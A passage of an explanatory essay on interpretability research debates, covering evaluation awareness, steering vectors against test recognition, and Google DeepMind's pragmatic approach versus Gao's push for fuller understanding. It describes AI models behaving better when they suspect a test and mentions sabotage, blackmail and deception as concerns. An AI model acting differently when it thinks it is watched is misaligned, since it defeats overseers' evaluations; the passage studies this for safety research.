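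*eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k*, a forum post about an independent study of six models, suggests that a model's own words are a poor measure of evaluation awareness. Whether a prompt looked like an evaluation or real use predicted changes in refusals more reliably than mentions of evaluation in the models' written reasoning did. The study covered refusals, not sabotage or blackmail, so it is only weak evidence about those behaviors. AI companies also can't be sure how common evaluation awareness is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says, as a limitation of its misalignment assessment, that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

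Even a vector that passes every check might fail on the next model. Suspecting a test and recognising a fictional scenario may be different states, and the next model could rely on a different one from the current model. A model that researchers trained to misbehave may also represent tests differently from one that became suspicious during ordinary training. The team could reduce this uncertainty by repeating the experiment on several models that acquired the behaviour in different ways.

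The success criterion can be met without knowing which cues made the model suspicious or how suspicion changed its decision. Google DeepMind's team sees the Sonnet 4.5 work's success with such incomplete knowledge as a strength, but by Gao's reasoning it is a weakness, because nobody could predict when the steering would stop working.

### What the two sides disagree about

Neither side wants the other to stop. Google DeepMind's team thinks some researchers should do undirected basic science, though its members disagree about how many. It argues only that the next researcher choosing a project should probably be more pragmatic, because it thinks curiosity-driven work already attracts more people than its value justifies. It concedes that it can't easily tell how many people are really working on full reverse-engineering.

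Some of the remaining disagreement is about time. Google DeepMind's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that AGI arrives in two to five. A commenter who defended Gao's position suggested judging a research plan by where it could lead after ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of help from AI. AI agents already run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. If agents can do ten years of work in one, a long plan becomes realistic even on a short schedule. But this is also a reason for people not to do work by hand now that agents could soon do easily. It might then be most useful to prepare stricter measures and small networks with known answers, because agents will need a way to check their explanations.

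The two sides also disagree about whether understanding accumulates. Potts lists interpretability findings that led to better models. Besides induction heads, he mentions a way of analysing image networks that its inventors used in 2013 to build a leading image classifier, and the discovery of "register tokens", which improved vision transformers. Others could build on these findings, but the findings made models more capable rather than safer. Sparse autoencoders are a less encouraging case. Google DeepMind's team would have expected years of work on them to make it easier to steer a model against an abstract concept such as evaluation awareness, but a vector from a single pair of prompts worked at least as well.

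The deepest disagreement is over whether partial understanding is enough. Google DeepMind's team suspects that networks contain some readable structure that drives the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. It thinks the field's successes have come from the readable part, and it is willing to ignore the rest or just limit how much the rest can matter. Gao wants to explain much more, though he admits that full understanding might not be possible. A commenter told him that it isn't, because a complete answer to even one question about a model would have to show that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model overturns it. The commenter added that if Gao would settle for less, his project would be hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one.

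How much of a model researchers need to understand depends on what they want to claim. To show that a model sometimes behaves well because it recognises a test, they need to find one such case and rule out side effects, which they can do without understanding most of the model. To show that a model will never deceive its users, they would have to exclude every mechanism that could lead to deception, including rare, messy ones. Simple methods and proxy tasks suit the first kind of claim, but the second needs something closer to what Gao or ARC hopes to build, and neither has it yet for a frontier model.
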